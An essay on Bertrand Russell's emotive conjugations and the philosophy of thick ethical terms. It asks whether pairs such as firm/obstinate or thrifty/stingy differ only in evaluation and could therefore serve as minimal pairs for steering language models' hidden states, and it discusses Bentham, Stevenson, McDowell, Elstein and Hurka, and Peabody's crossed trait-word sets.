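# Emotive conjugations such as firm, obstinate and pig-headed as minimal pairs for steering language models

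## Russell's conjugation and the idea of a minimal pair

An emotive conjugation is a set of terms, such as *firm*, *obstinate* and *pig-headed*, that a speaker presents as the same description of a person but with less approval in each term. It is also called a Russell conjugation, after the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who popularized the form with a joke on BBC radio in 1948. The joke suggests that two people can agree about what someone is like and choose different words only because one admires it more than the other. If so, such words would be useful to people who study language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers. Subtracting the list for *obstinate* from the list for *firm* should then leave numbers that represent only approval, which a researcher could measure and also add back into the model to change what it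 writes.

### The joke and the competition

Russell made the remark on *The Brains Trust*, a BBC discussion programme. The quotation site WIST (2004) dates the broadcast to 26 April 1948. According to the American magazine Time, he pretended to conjugate an irregular verb: "I am firm; you are obstinate; he is a pig-headed fool." In a grammar book, a conjugation shows how a verb changes with the person (I am, you are, he is). In Russell's version the adjective changes too, becoming less flattering from "I" to "you" to "he".

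The *New Statesman and Nation*, a London weekly that ran reader competitions for epigrams and limericks, then asked for more conjugations like Russell's. Time reported 650 entries. Harvard Magazine's *Quotation Q & A* (2010) identifies the contest as Week-end Competition No. 952, reports 2,000 entries, and says the best were published in the issue of 5 June 1948, while WIST gives the date as 15 May. Time's figure is probably more accurate because its report came only a week after the results. A blog post, *Emotive conjugations*, reports 2,000 entries for a different contest, which Richard Lederer ran in the *Telegraph* in 1969, so somebody may have confused the two.

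One of the winners that Time reprinted was "I am sparkling; you are unusually talkative; he is drunk." A reader of Harvard Magazine remembered another, in which I have reconsidered, you have changed your mind and he has gone back on his word. *Emotive conjugations* adds a third, probably from the same competition: "I am righteously indignant; you are annoyed; he is making a fuss over nothing." The blog post objects that Wikipedia credited the last two to Russell, and WIST notes that people sometimes credit Russell's own line to the journalist Katharine Whitehorn.

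### The word and the person change together

Much of the humour comes from the pronouns. *Firm* goes with *I* and *pig-headed fool* goes with *he*, so the joke is partly about words and partly about how indulgently speakers judge themselves. Russell had noticed the pattern nineteen years earlier in *Marriage and Morals* (1929), where he wrote of sexual conduct: "What we do ourselves is 'gallantry'; what others do is 'fornication'."

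Russell's conjugation changes more than the speaker's approval, which complicates an experiment. If a researcher compares a model's activations for "I am firm" with those for "He is a pig-headed fool", some of the difference will come from approval and disapproval, some from the switch from first person to third, and some from the grammar, since *firm* is an adjective and *a pig-headed fool* is a noun phrase. Adding that difference to the model's activations might make its prose warmer, or it might just produce more sentences that begin with *I*.

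A researcher can separate the effects of the term and the person by varying one at a time. Three persons and three terms make nine sentences, of which Russell used three. Some of the nine differ only in the term (he is firm, he is obstinate, he is pig-headed), and others only in the person (I am obstinate, you are obstinate, he is obstinate). The second comparison is also worth running because a model may well have learned the human habit of describing oneself kindly from its training text, and a researcher would want to know how much of an apparent effect of the term comes from that habit.

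### Description, evaluation and thick terms

In *Marriage and Morals*, Russell credited the idea of sorting words this way to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism. In *A Table of the Springs of Action*, Bentham sorted the names people give to motives into three columns: *eulogistic* names, which convey approval, *dyslogistic* names, which convey disapproval, and neutral names. For the desire for wealth, he listed four single words that convey approval (economy, frugality, thrift and thriftiness) and seventeen that convey disapproval, including parsimony, stinginess, miserliness and avarice. He found no single neutral word, so he used phrases instead.

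Bentham also explained the gap in his notes to the table. He argued that people seldom mention a motive unless they want their hearers to approve or disapprove of it, so they have little use for a neutral name. This is especially clear with money, where people praise whichever of spending or saving benefits them and criticize the other. An heir praises the old man's thrift, while his tradesmen complain that he is stingy. Russell's joke is similar, but the bias in it comes from vanity rather than self-interest.

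Bentham had already set out the underlying distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he wrote that the name of a motive rarely expresses the motive and nothing more. A word used "in a good sense" brings to mind both the thing it names and the speaker's satisfaction at the thought of it. One awkward result is that anyone who says a good deed came from avarice seems to contradict himself, even if the claim is true.

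A term's *description* is what it conveys about what a person or act is like, apart from whether that is good or bad. Its *evaluation* is the approval or disapproval that comes with it. If a friend calls a woman who rarely spends money *thrifty*, he conveys that she spends little and that he approves. If he calls her *stingy*, he gives the same description, at least on a first reading, but disapproves. Philosophers call such words *thick terms* because they both describe and evaluate. *Good* and *bad* are thin terms, which evaluate but describe almost nothing. The phrase "spends less than a tenth of her income" gives a description with almost no evaluation.

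Russell's moral philosophy gave him a reason to think that a word's description and its evaluation can easily be separated. *Russell's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that for most of his life after 1913 he held that moral judgments do not state facts but express emotions, desires or even commands. Someone who holds this view can treat the evaluation in *stingy* as a feeling added to a fact. In 1929 Russell wrote that almost every word of blame has a synonym of praise. Calling the two words synonyms is a strong claim, and the method for language models depends on it. Bentham made a weaker claim, which covered motives but not actions. He said that a man who kills for money and a man who ploughs a field for money have precisely the same motive, though people call it lucre in one case and industry in the other.

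Russell advised writers to avoid both kinds of loaded word and use "extra-marital sexual relations", however dull that sounds. But a researcher looking for evaluation inside a model needs the loaded words, ideally in pairs that match as closely as possible in everything else.

### Minimal pairs

Linguists' standard tool for comparisons of this sort is the *minimal pair*, two items that differ in only one respect, so that any difference in effect must come from that respect. The English words *let* and *lit* differ only in their vowels, so the vowels must account for the difference in meaning, and a linguist can conclude that English treats them as distinct sounds. *Let* and *sit* would not support that conclusion, because they differ in both the first consonant and the vowel, and either might account for the difference in meaning. Linguists in the middle of the twentieth century relied heavily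 on minimal pairs to work out the sound systems of languages that nobody had yet written down.

The same reasoning applies outside the study of sounds. *When Steering Works*, an online account of an experiment on two language models, describes recordings of a few short replies, such as "Okay" and "Sounds good", each spoken in an enthusiastic, a neutral and a resigned voice. The words stayed the same, so any difference between the three versions came from the voice. The experiment concerned emotional *valence*, meaning how positive or negative something feels. Valence is related to evaluation but distinct from it, since a person can feel miserable about conduct that everyone admires. Pairs of texts are more common in work on models. The collection *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* includes 1,000 pairs of formal and informal responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt,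 and its makers use such pairs to change a model's tone.

*Thrifty* and *stingy* would be a minimal pair for evaluation if their descriptive meanings were identical. But with *let* and *lit*, a phonologist can list the sounds in each word and count how many differ. Meanings have no such list of parts, so a researcher who pairs *thrifty* with *stingy* is relying on a judgment that only the evaluation differs.

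### Hidden states, directions and steering

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and then processes them in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta that anyone can download, has 32 layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the *hidden state* at that token and layer. *When Steering Works* reports that each list has 4,096 numbers in its Llama model and 3,584 in its Qwen model, which Alibaba made. A hidden state reflects the preceding words as well as the token itself, so *firm* has different hidden states in "my teacher is firm" and "my mattress is firm".

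Two numbers give a position on a map, and "north-east" is a way of changing both that works from any starting point. A hidden state is also a position, but it takes thousands of numbers to specify. A *direction* is a way of changing those numbers, and some of the many possible directions may correspond to properties that people can recognise. If the hidden states of approving terms tend to lie further along some direction than those of disapproving terms, researchers can call it an *evaluative direction*.

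*Steering* means deliberately changing a model's hidden states. While the model generates text, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, the *steering vector*, to its hidden states at a chosen layer, and the model continues from the altered numbers. This doesn't require retraining, and the model returns to its old behaviour once the addition stops. Steering can target grammar. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied tense and aspect, which involve changes such as *he walks* to *he walked*.

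The steering target can also be a single word. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a model from one noun towards a related one, such as from *treasury* to *bank*. They wrote pairs of prompts as guessing games. One prompt gave the clues *money*, *finance*, *teller* and *account*, which point to *bank*. Its partner replaced *teller* and *account* with *bonds* and *reserve*, which point to *treasury*. They averaged the model's hidden states on each side of many such pairs and used the difference between the averages as the steering vector. They then looked at how the model completed openings such as "The government moved public reserves to the".

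Another language model graded the endings from 0, for no improvement, to 2, for a clear shift to the target word. Across fifteen target words in Llama-3.1-8B, the average grade was 1.28 when the opening already suited the target word, 0.66 when it called for the original word, and 0.18 when it was unrelated. The vector therefore worked mostly where it was supposed to, but when the opening called for the original word, the average was below the grade for a partial shift.

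### What the method promises

Those prompts share clues for the same reason that *let* and *lit* share consonants. Whatever two prompts have in common should contribute about equally to both hidden states, and subtraction removes it. Wang and colleagues write that in the ideal case, where two sets of prompts differ only in the target concept, the difference between their hidden states isolates the direction for that concept. They add that real sets often differ in other ways, including length, syntax and answer format, and that the resulting vector may then encode those differences as well.

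Emotive conjugations seem unusually well suited to producing pairs that differ only in evaluation. "He is thrifty" and "He is stingy" have the same grammar and describe the same person, who spends little money. If the two words differ only in evaluation, then the difference between the model's hidden states for the two sentences represents evaluation alone. A researcher could use that difference to measure how favourably a model is describing someone. Adding it to the hidden states while the model writes should change *stingy* to *thrifty* without changing the facts of the story. It should also change *pig-headed* to *firm*, since evaluation is supposed to be the same in every pair.

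Steering a model with Russell's own triples is still a proposal, and no published study appears to have done it. The closest existing work is *the russell conjugation illuminator*, a tool that its maker presented on the forum LessWrong. It has a language model rewrite loaded passages with the opposite slant, but does not alter the model's hidden states.

The proposal depends on the condition that Wang and colleagues state and that Russell took for granted in his joke. Do firm, obstinate and pig-headed, or thrifty and stingy, differ only in evaluation? If not, what does a model write when a researcher steers it along the difference between them?

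## Whether firm, obstinate and pig-headed describe the same conduct

A man with a bad cough asks his doctor for antibiotics, and she refuses. He comes back twice that week to argue, and she refuses both times. The receptionist calls her firm, while the patient calls her obstinate. Both are talking about the same three refusals, so the two words seem to describe the same conduct, and the choice between them seems to depend only on whose side the speaker is on. Philosophers have argued about such claims since the mid-twentieth century, usually with words like *courageous*, *cruel* and *lewd*.

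### The case for a shared description

The argument for Russell's view comes mainly from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson and the English philosopher R. M. Hare, and has four steps.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree. *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963) separates disagreement in belief, where two opinions cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where two preferences cannot both be satisfied. Doctors who differ over the cause of an illness disagree in belief, and friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude. Most moral arguments involve both. But Stevenson thought two people could share all their beliefs, make no mistake in reasoning and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position, though he would not say how likely this was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*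 quotes his example of a boy who agrees with his mother that football is dangerous but wants to play anyway. She might use "reckless" for the same conduct that he would call "brave".

Words convey attitudes separately from facts. Through long use, a word can acquire a lasting tendency to express the speaker's feelings and arouse similar ones in the hearer, which Stevenson called its *emotive meaning*. Suppose a guest who was bored all evening tells his hostess that he enjoyed the party. He said something false and meant her to believe it, which is ordinarily enough for a lie. Yet nobody would tell him "you lied to her" without a smile, because it would sound like a reproach. On Stevenson's account, the word *lied* fits the facts, and only its emotive meaning stops people from using it.

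It follows, as the third step, that a thick term is a description with an evaluation added. *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) lists Stevenson and Hare among the philosophers who held this view. On their analysis, to apply a thick term to something is to say that it has certain descriptive properties and is good or bad for having them. Their clearest example is the insult *Kraut*, which applies to exactly the same people as *German* and adds contempt. Hare used such insults to argue against the British philosopher Philippa Foot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Foot had argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing disrespect must accept that it is rude, and so must condemn it. Hare replied that by the same reasoning, anyone who accepts that a man is German would have to despise him, because English happens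 to have a contemptuous word for Germans.

If a thick term combines a description with an evaluation, two terms can share a description but carry opposite evaluations, as "firm" and "pig-headed" would. Two people who agree about everything the doctor did can then choose different words without either being wrong about the facts or about English.

Evidence from ordinary speech only partly supports this account. "Taking the last piece of cake is selfish, but I don't mean that it's bad in any way" sounds wrong to most people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports survey results consistent with this. So speakers cannot cancel the evaluation in *selfish* just by denying it, though they can sometimes set a word's evaluation aside less directly, as in "Whether or not it's a good thing, Isolde can be truthfully and neutrally described as chaste", which many people accept.

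Even if the first three steps are right, they show only that pairs with the same description could exist. *German* and *Kraut* are such a pair, although *German* is neutral rather than approving. A general theory of thick terms doesn't settle whether *firm* and *obstinate* are another, because that is a question about two particular English words.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that the important thick terms do not divide into a description and an evaluation. He imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider trying to learn when its members use their word for it. If the word were just a description plus approval, the outsider could learn the description by itself and predict how people would use the word in new cases, without trying to understand what they admired. McDowell thought the outsider could not do this without making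 some sense of their admiration, though he would not have to share it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument two premises. The first is that if people could split a term into an evaluation and a description that covers exactly the cases the term does, somebody could learn where the term applies without grasping its evaluative point. The second is that nobody can learn it that way. The conclusion is that people cannot split the term like that.

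Bernard Williams, who named thick and thin concepts in 1985, argued that if *courageous* were a description plus approval, there could be a purely neutral word for the same acts. He saw no reason to expect that one would always be available. Bentham could find no neutral noun for the desire for wealth and thought that people had too little use for one, but on Williams's view there may be nothing for such a noun to mean.

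The argument has some force against *firm*. Suppose someone tells an outsider that the word applies to people who do not readily change their minds. He will correctly apply it to the doctor, but also to a man who insists that his train leaves at nine even though the timetable lists it at eight and the station staff confirm this. English speakers would not call that man firm. To avoid the mistake, the outsider has to see what people like about firmness, which is roughly that a firm person does not give in to mere pressure.

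*Firm* and *obstinate* might still apply to the same people, since two words can both lack a neutral equivalent and yet cover the same cases. But it would be a strange coincidence if the conduct people group together because they admire it exactly matched the conduct they group together because they dislike it. We can find out by looking at cases.

### Three tests

In the *contradiction test*, a speaker says that someone is firm but not obstinate. If the two words had the same description, the speaker would be affirming and denying the same thing. The test assumes that *not* denies the description and leaves the evaluation in place. Some evidence for this is that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reject the sexual morality behind the word *chaste* are as reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" as "Isolde is chaste".

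But speakers can also use *not* to reject a word rather than a fact. "He's not a Kraut, he's a German" makes sense as a rebuke. It is better to use a sentence where nobody has already said the objectionable word, such as one in a job advertisement. If a school advertised for a head teacher who is firm but not obstinate, some applicants would not qualify. If it advertised for a German who is not a Kraut, there would be no way to decide which Germans to reject.

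The *case test* is to look for a person who fits one word and not the other, whoever is speaking. The speakers should include someone who is pleased with the outcome, because otherwise everybody might pick the unflattering word only because they dislike the conduct. The man at the station passes this check, since a business rival who is delighted that he will miss his train would still not call him firm, and might well say "thank heaven he's so obstinate".

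In the *new-fact test*, a fair-minded speaker learns a new fact about the person and switches words. This is the weakest of the three tests because, as Stevenson pointed out, attitudes often depend on beliefs. For example, a child stops wanting to touch a live coal once he believes it will burn him. A new fact might therefore change the speaker's approval, and so the choice of word, even if both words had the same descriptive meaning. A switch is good evidence of a descriptive difference only if the case test finds one too.

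All three tests rely on judgments about invented cases, and readers may disagree with some of the judgments below. The ratings of trait words that psychologists have collected from large groups of people are a useful check.

### Firm, obstinate and pig-headed

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle draws a distinction very close to the one in Russell's joke. He compares obstinate people with self-controlled people, who also hold to their decisions. The self-controlled person resists passion and appetite but will sometimes give way to an argument, whereas the obstinate person refuses to listen to argument and often gives in to pleasure. Aristotle says that some obstinate people enjoy feeling victorious when they hold out against an argument, and that it pains them to see their opinion overturned.

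Aristotle notes that giving up a resolution is not always weakness. In a play by Sophocles, Ulysses persuades Neoptolemus to lie, but Neoptolemus goes back on the plan because he loves the truth. Self-control in Aristotle's sense is narrower than firmness in English, since it mainly concerns bodily appetites. Still, his question about whether the obstinate man responds to good reasons also applies to the English words.

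Suppose that on the patient's fourth visit a laboratory report shows a bacterial infection that antibiotics would cure. If the doctor reads it and writes a prescription, she was firm, but if she refuses to look at it, she was obstinate, and even the loyal receptionist will struggle to call her firm. The first three refusals are the same in both versions of the story. The two words therefore fit the same conduct until a good reason to change turns up, and after that only one of them fits. When the receptionist and the patient chose their words after the third visit, they were partly guessing how she would respond to evidence she had not yet been shown.

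This also suggests that vanity is not the only reason for the pronouns in the joke. A speaker knows his own reasons for refusing to budge, but often sees only that other people refuse.

*Obstinate* and *pig-headed* are much closer to each other than either is to *firm*. "Obstinate but not pig-headed" is possible, but it sounds like a remark about degree, as in "warm but not hot". It is hard to think of someone who clearly fits one word and not the other, or of a fact that would make a fair speaker switch between them. *Pig-headed* is ruder and hints at stupidity, but otherwise this pair comes near to what Russell's joke requires. However, both words are disapproving, so a researcher who compares them would learn about degrees of disapproval but little about how disapproval differs from approval.

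The full line that Time printed ends with "a pig-headed fool", and *fool* adds a claim about the person's judgment in general. A brilliant lawyer who refuses, against all advice, to settle one hopeless case is pig-headed about that case, but she isn't a fool, because her judgment is good in everything else. Cutting the noun to get three matching adjectives therefore removes part of the description.

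### Thrifty and stingy, brave and reckless

Whether someone is thrifty or stingy depends largely on who goes without. A woman who wears a patched coat and walks to save the bus fare, but feeds her guests well and lends to her sister, is thrifty but not stingy. A man who dresses expensively and never buys a round of drinks is stingy but not thrifty. Anyone could check these differences in their bank statements. Bentham's heir and tradesmen, who disagree about the same old man, are also affected differently by his saving. The tradesmen are among those who go without, while the heir will inherit the savings. Self-interest affects both the words they choose and the facts they notice.

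An example from the British philosopher Simon Blackburn fits Russell's view better. *Frugal* is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. Blackburn concluded that most supposed thick terms are purely descriptive words that people use to praise or blame as the situation requires. That is plausible for *frugal*, which can describe a hermit as well as a host. It is less plausible for *stingy*, because calling a hermit stingy raises the question of whom he failed to give to.

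Whether someone is *brave* or *reckless* depends on whether the risk is worth taking. A man who swims out into a storm is brave if he does it to save a child and reckless if he does it to fetch his hat. Elstein and Hurka contrast the Spartan soldiers who held the pass at Thermopylae, risking death to protect Greek civilization, with someone who risks death to keep a nickel from a robber demanding "A nickel or your life".

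In his chapter on courage in Book 3, Aristotle defines the courageous man as one who fears and faces the right things, from the right motive, in the right manner and at the right time. The foolhardy man is overconfident about things that really are dangerous. Aristotle also describes a difference that a bystander could observe. The foolhardy are eager before the danger arrives and fall away once it does, while the courageous are quiet beforehand and keen in action. He thought the typical foolhardy man was a braggart who imitated courage and was "a coward at bottom". In a more modern translation, the coward, the overconfident person and the courageous person face the same situations but are differently disposed towards them.

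Only one of these two descriptive differences, what the risk was for, carries over into modern English. The word "reckless" does not imply losing one's nerve, since a reckless driver does not usually slow down when the road becomes dangerous.

*Brave* and *reckless* raise a complication that *firm* and *obstinate* don't. A man who runs into a collapsing house to look for survivors, with almost no chance of coming out alive, seems to be both brave and reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for the philosopher Brent Kyle's analysis of *courageous* as, roughly, true to a good cause despite the risk. Many reckless acts fit that analysis. If one act can be both, the two words are not opposing judgments of a single quality. *Brave* may have more to do with how someone handles fear, and *reckless* with how badly he has weighed the danger.

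### Entries that add plain facts

The competition winners are funnier than Russell's line partly because they change more of the facts from one phrase to the next. The step from *unusually talkative* to *drunk* adds a claim about alcohol, which a blood test could disprove. In the conjugation that runs from reconsidering to changing one's mind to going back on one's word, the last phrase adds a promise. Someone who plans a holiday in Spain and goes to France instead has changed his mind, but he has broken his word only if he promised somebody he would go to Spain. Reconsidering also differs from changing one's mind, since people often reconsider a decision and then stick to it.

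The table gives the results for all of these pairs, with *German* and *Kraut* for comparison.

| Pair | Does "one but not the other" make sense? | Case that fits only one | New fact that would change the word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German / Kraut | No, except to reject the word | None | None | Same description |
| obstinate / pig-headed | Yes, as a matter of degree | None clear | None clear | Nearly the same description, but both disapproving |
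| firm / obstinate | Yes | A doctor who won't look at a laboratory report | She changed course when she saw good evidence | Differ in response to reasons |
| thrifty / stingy | Yes | A woman in a patched coat who feeds her guests well | Her guests went hungry | Differ in who goes without |
| brave / reckless | Yes, and so does "both" | A man who swims out in a storm for his hat | There was a child in the water | Differ in what the risk is for |
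| pig-headed / pig-headed fool | Yes | A brilliant lawyer who won't settle one case | Her judgment is poor in everything else too | Second adds a general lack of judgment |
| unusually talkative / drunk | Yes | A chatty guest drinking water | He had finished a bottle of wine | Second adds alcohol |
| changed his mind / gone back on his word | Yes | A change of holiday plans | He had promised to go | Second adds a promise |

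### Whether "too much" is just more evaluation

Someone who sides with Russell can accept the middle of the table and still deny that it matters. An obstinate person holds to a decision too long, or without good reason. A reckless person takes a bigger risk than the goal is worth. But *too long*, *good reason* and *worth* are evaluative. One of the competition entries makes the evaluation explicit by contrasting being *righteously* indignant with making a fuss *over nothing*. On this view, the differences the tests found are only evaluative, and the words still describe the same conduct.

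Aristotle's account seems to invite the reply, but measuring a quantity would not be enough to identify the excess he describes. In Book 2 of the *Ethics* he writes that a man who goes to meet every danger becomes rash, and that excess and defect both destroy courage. Although that sounds measurable, in Book 3 he explains the excess in terms of what a person *ought* to fear.

Elstein and Hurka give the most careful version of this idea. They grant McDowell's premise that nobody can tell where an interesting thick term applies without making evaluations. But they argue that such terms can still be broken down into description and thin evaluation, because an analysis can include evaluation in more than one place. They offer two patterns for such an analysis.

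In one pattern, the description specifies a general type of property but leaves the exact property open. Calling an act *selfish*, as opposed to its motive, means calling it wrong because it in some way favours the agent's happiness over other people's. The word's meaning doesn't specify how much favouring is wrong. Suppose someone takes 10 units of happiness for himself when he could have given 11 to others. A strict impartialist will call that selfish. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves a little will not, but would if he could have given others 1,000. The two agree about the numbers and the meaning of *selfish* but disagree about what is wrong.

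In the other pattern, the description itself contains a second evaluation. Calling an act *courageous* means, roughly, calling it good because the agent accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm. This evaluates both the act as a whole and the goods at stake. *Integrity*, which is close to firmness, works the same way, since it involves sticking to a significantly good goal despite temptations and distractions. A man who keeps up his beer mat collection while the Nazis rise to power around him is persistent, but Elstein and Hurka point out that hardly anyone would credit him with integrity.

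Their example of *nepotism* fits "too much" best. A parent might care 20 times as much about her own child's happiness as about a stranger's. Someone who thinks the right ratio is 10 to 1 will call her nepotistic, and someone who thinks it is 30 to 1 will not.

Elstein and Hurka do not discuss *firm* and *obstinate*, but their second pattern extends to the pair easily:

- **Firm:** it is good that she holds to her decision under pressure, because her reasons for holding to it are better than the reasons for changing.
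- **Obstinate:** it is bad that she holds to her decision under pressure, because the reasons for changing are better.

Both analyses have the same descriptive part: she holds to her decision under pressure. The rest of each is evaluative and uses only *good*, *bad* and *better*. On this analysis, the reply therefore succeeds for Russell's own pair and works reasonably well for *brave* and *reckless*. It works less well for *thrifty* and *stingy*, because we can tell whether other people go without things without evaluating anything, and it does not work at all for *drunk*.

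A minimal pair should differ in one respect, but these two analyses differ in two. One evaluation is of the doctor's conduct and the other is of her reasons. The evaluation of her reasons also has consequences for other doctors, because if the case against antibiotics is strong, they should refuse to use antibiotics too, whatever anybody thinks of this doctor. Elstein and Hurka similarly argue that if Greek civilization was valuable enough for the Spartans to die for, it was also worth promoting in peacetime.

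The second evaluation also leads readers to infer facts. Nearly everyone thinks a dangerous swim is justified to save a child but not to retrieve a hat, so a reader who learns only that the swimmer was reckless will guess that no child was in the water. Changing *reckless* to *brave* therefore changes what that reader believes about the event, even if the two words have no purely descriptive difference in meaning. Averaging over many pairs would not obviously help a researcher who wants a vector for approval alone, because the same judgment about reasons or goals recurs across pairs.

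Sometimes both speakers know all the facts. Elstein and Hurka describe a woman who sacrifices her career to make a purely symbolic protest against something her company has done. People who think symbolic acts are valuable in themselves may call her courageous, and people who care only about results will call her foolhardy. A real disagreement is unlikely to come closer to Stevenson's picture than this. But the two groups still disagree about the value of symbolic protest, and their different opinions of the woman follow from that.

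One answer from McDowell's side is that the analysis gets the order of judgment backwards. Nobody can first decide that a goal is good and then conclude that sticking to it shows integrity, because whether the goal is good in the relevant way depends on prior judgments about integrity. Elstein and Hurka reply that, if that were so, someone could know that a goal was worth dying for and still have to work out whether it was worth sticking to despite distractions. They add that it would be a coincidence that, if the Spartans showed courage by fighting, they would have shown integrity by refusing money to leave.

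Another answer, which Elstein and Hurka credit to the philosopher Simon Kirchin, is that people can judge the goal separately but need a further judgment, which no rule captures, to move from "a good goal" to "integrity". Elstein and Hurka reply that a description which leaves some properties open already makes room for further judgments, and they ask why we should think more are needed. Their replies seem stronger in both exchanges, but they set out only to rebut one argument against splitting thick terms and did not claim to have proved that every thick term splits.

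The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to Russell's triple. If McDowell is right, *firm* has no separate description for *obstinate* to share. If Elstein and Hurka are right, the two words can share a description, but speakers use them to judge the person's reasons as well as the person. The same dispute can arise over a single word, as with *lie* and the party guest's polite untruth. Stevenson thought the untruth was a lie that people are too kind to call one. McDowell could answer that people don't consider it a lie, because they see nothing wrong with it.

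### A shared core with different edges

In *Translating near-synonyms*, Edmonds proposed a way for a translation program to store words with nearly the same meaning. He grouped words such as *provide*, *supply* and *furnish* into a *cluster*. Each cluster has a core concept, here making something available, which must fit the situation before the program can use any of the words. It also has peripheral concepts that only some of the words convey. For instance, *provide* may suggest foresight, and *supply* may suggest making up for a shortage.

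For each peripheral concept, the program records how often a word conveys it (never, sometimes or always), how strongly, and whether by emphasis, suggestion, implication or denotation. It records the speaker's attitude separately and links it to the person it is about. Edmonds gives the example of *poor*, which can be derogatory, and the French *démunis*, which probably is not.

Russell's words fit this scheme well. The core meaning would be that someone does not readily change her mind. Peripherally, *firm* would suggest resistance to pressure and *obstinate* resistance to argument, while *pig-headed* would sometimes add stupidity. The attitudes would run from approval to contempt. Because the scheme lists attitude separately, it allows two words to differ only in attitude. But Edmonds expected such pairs to be rare, since he thought near-synonyms most likely differ in fine details of what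 they denote.

The scheme also helps explain why Russell's joke sounds right at first and then doesn't hold up. Many of these peripheral meanings are only implied, so a reader can decide that the writer did not intend them. A grandmother who calls a toddler obstinate for refusing his carrots is probably not accusing him of ignoring the evidence. In casual remarks like hers, the words mainly convey their core meaning, and *firm*, *obstinate* and *pig-headed* describe nearly the same conduct. The differences matter when someone has to decide which word is fair.

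An experimenter might try to remove the differences by stating the facts in the sentence around the word. "She studied the laboratory report, found that it belonged to another patient, and refused again" leaves little doubt about her reasons. But it makes *firm* a fair description and *obstinate* an unfair one, so the two versions are no longer equally believable. If the sentence is only "She refused again", both words fit, but readers will infer good reasons from *firm* and bad ones from *obstinate*.

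## How psychologists crossed evaluation with description

Psychologists have asked hundreds of people to rate each other on trait words, whereas invented cases test one reader's ear for English at a time. The psychologists met the same difficulty in another form. Suppose several people rate a neighbour on a scale from *generous* to *stingy*, and he comes out near the stingy end. He may hold on to his money, or the raters may dislike him. The scale can't distinguish these explanations, because its two ends differ in approval as well as in the behaviour they describe. Most everyday opposites, such as *kind* and *cruel*, have the same problem. In 1967 the psychologist Dean Peabody avoided it by choosing trait words in sets of four.

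### Four words instead of two

Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, describe the method. Peabody looked for two contrasting descriptions that each had an approving and a disapproving term. The four terms make up a crossed set:

| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on to money | thrifty | stingy |
| Parts with money easily | generous | extravagant |

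Another of his sets was *cautious*, *timid*, *bold* and *rash*. Cautious and timid people both avoid risks, and bold and rash people both take them, but *cautious* and *bold* are the more favorable words.

If each word stands for a number, such as how well a rater thinks it fits somebody, then two sums separate evaluation from description:

evaluation = (thrifty + generous) − (stingy + extravagant)

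description = (thrifty + stingy) − (generous + extravagant)

In the first sum, each bracket contains one word for keeping money and one for parting with it, so the descriptive difference cancels out. In the second, each bracket contains one word of praise and one of blame, so the evaluation cancels out.

Suppose Bentham's heir and tradesman, who disagreed about the same old man, each rate how well the four words fit him, from 0 to 6. The heir gives *thrifty* 6, *stingy* 3, *generous* 1 and *extravagant* 0. The tradesman gives them 3, 6, 0 and 1. On evaluation, the heir scores (6 + 1) − (3 + 0) = 4, and the tradesman scores (3 + 0) − (6 + 1) = −4. On description, they both score 8. They agree that the old man is reluctant to spend money but disagree about whether to like him for it.

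*Thrifty* and *stingy* also differ descriptively in who goes without, and a crossed set removes some of this difference. *Stingy* and *generous* are both about what other people get, while *thrifty* and *extravagant* are mostly about how someone manages their own money. Each bracket in the evaluation sum has one word of each kind, so this difference in topic cancels. But generosity benefits other people and stinginess hurts them, and that does not cancel, because *generous* is on the approving side and *stingy* on the disapproving side. The evaluation sum should therefore include some concern for others along with approval.

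Published figures allow a rough check. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, analysed seven collections of ratings on the same 57 scales. In five of them, students rated themselves or people they knew, including people they did not like. In the other two, judges rated how similar the words were in meaning. Peabody and Goldberg used *factor analysis*, which finds a few underlying dimensions in a large table of ratings. They arranged the three largest dimensions as general evaluation, *tight* versus *loose* (roughly, controlling one's impulses or indulging them) and *assertive* versus *unassertive*. Each scale has a *loading* on each dimension, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely the scale follows that dimension.

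The first two rows below are their averages across the seven collections. Adding and subtracting those rows gives the last two, which are the evaluation and description sums for the crossed set.

| | Evaluation | Tight | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| thrifty rather than extravagant | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.15 |
| generous rather than stingy | 0.39 | −0.46 | −0.20 |
| evaluation sum | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.35 |
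| description sum | −0.21 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Each scale by itself mixes evaluation with tightness. The evaluation sum removes nearly all the tightness but keeps a loading of −0.35 towards the unassertive end. Peabody and Goldberg remark that some of the favourable words at that end, such as *kind* and *unselfish*, imply concern for others, so this loading is about what one would expect. The description sum still contains some evaluation (−0.21) because the gap in approval is wider between *generous* and *stingy* than between *thrifty* and *extravagant*. A researcher could reduce that by choosing pairs with equal gaps, but this would not affect the concern for others that words like *kind* imply.

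*The evaluative face of a descriptive model*, a later critique of Peabody's sets, suggests that the problem is more general. It relates the sets to a model with two kinds of evaluation: *communion*, or how someone treats other people, and *agency*, or how effectively he pursues his own goals. On that view, *stingy* mainly criticizes how someone treats others, while *extravagant* mainly criticizes how effectively he pursues his goals, and grouping both words as "disapproving" hides the difference.

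### The 1967 study and the argument over it

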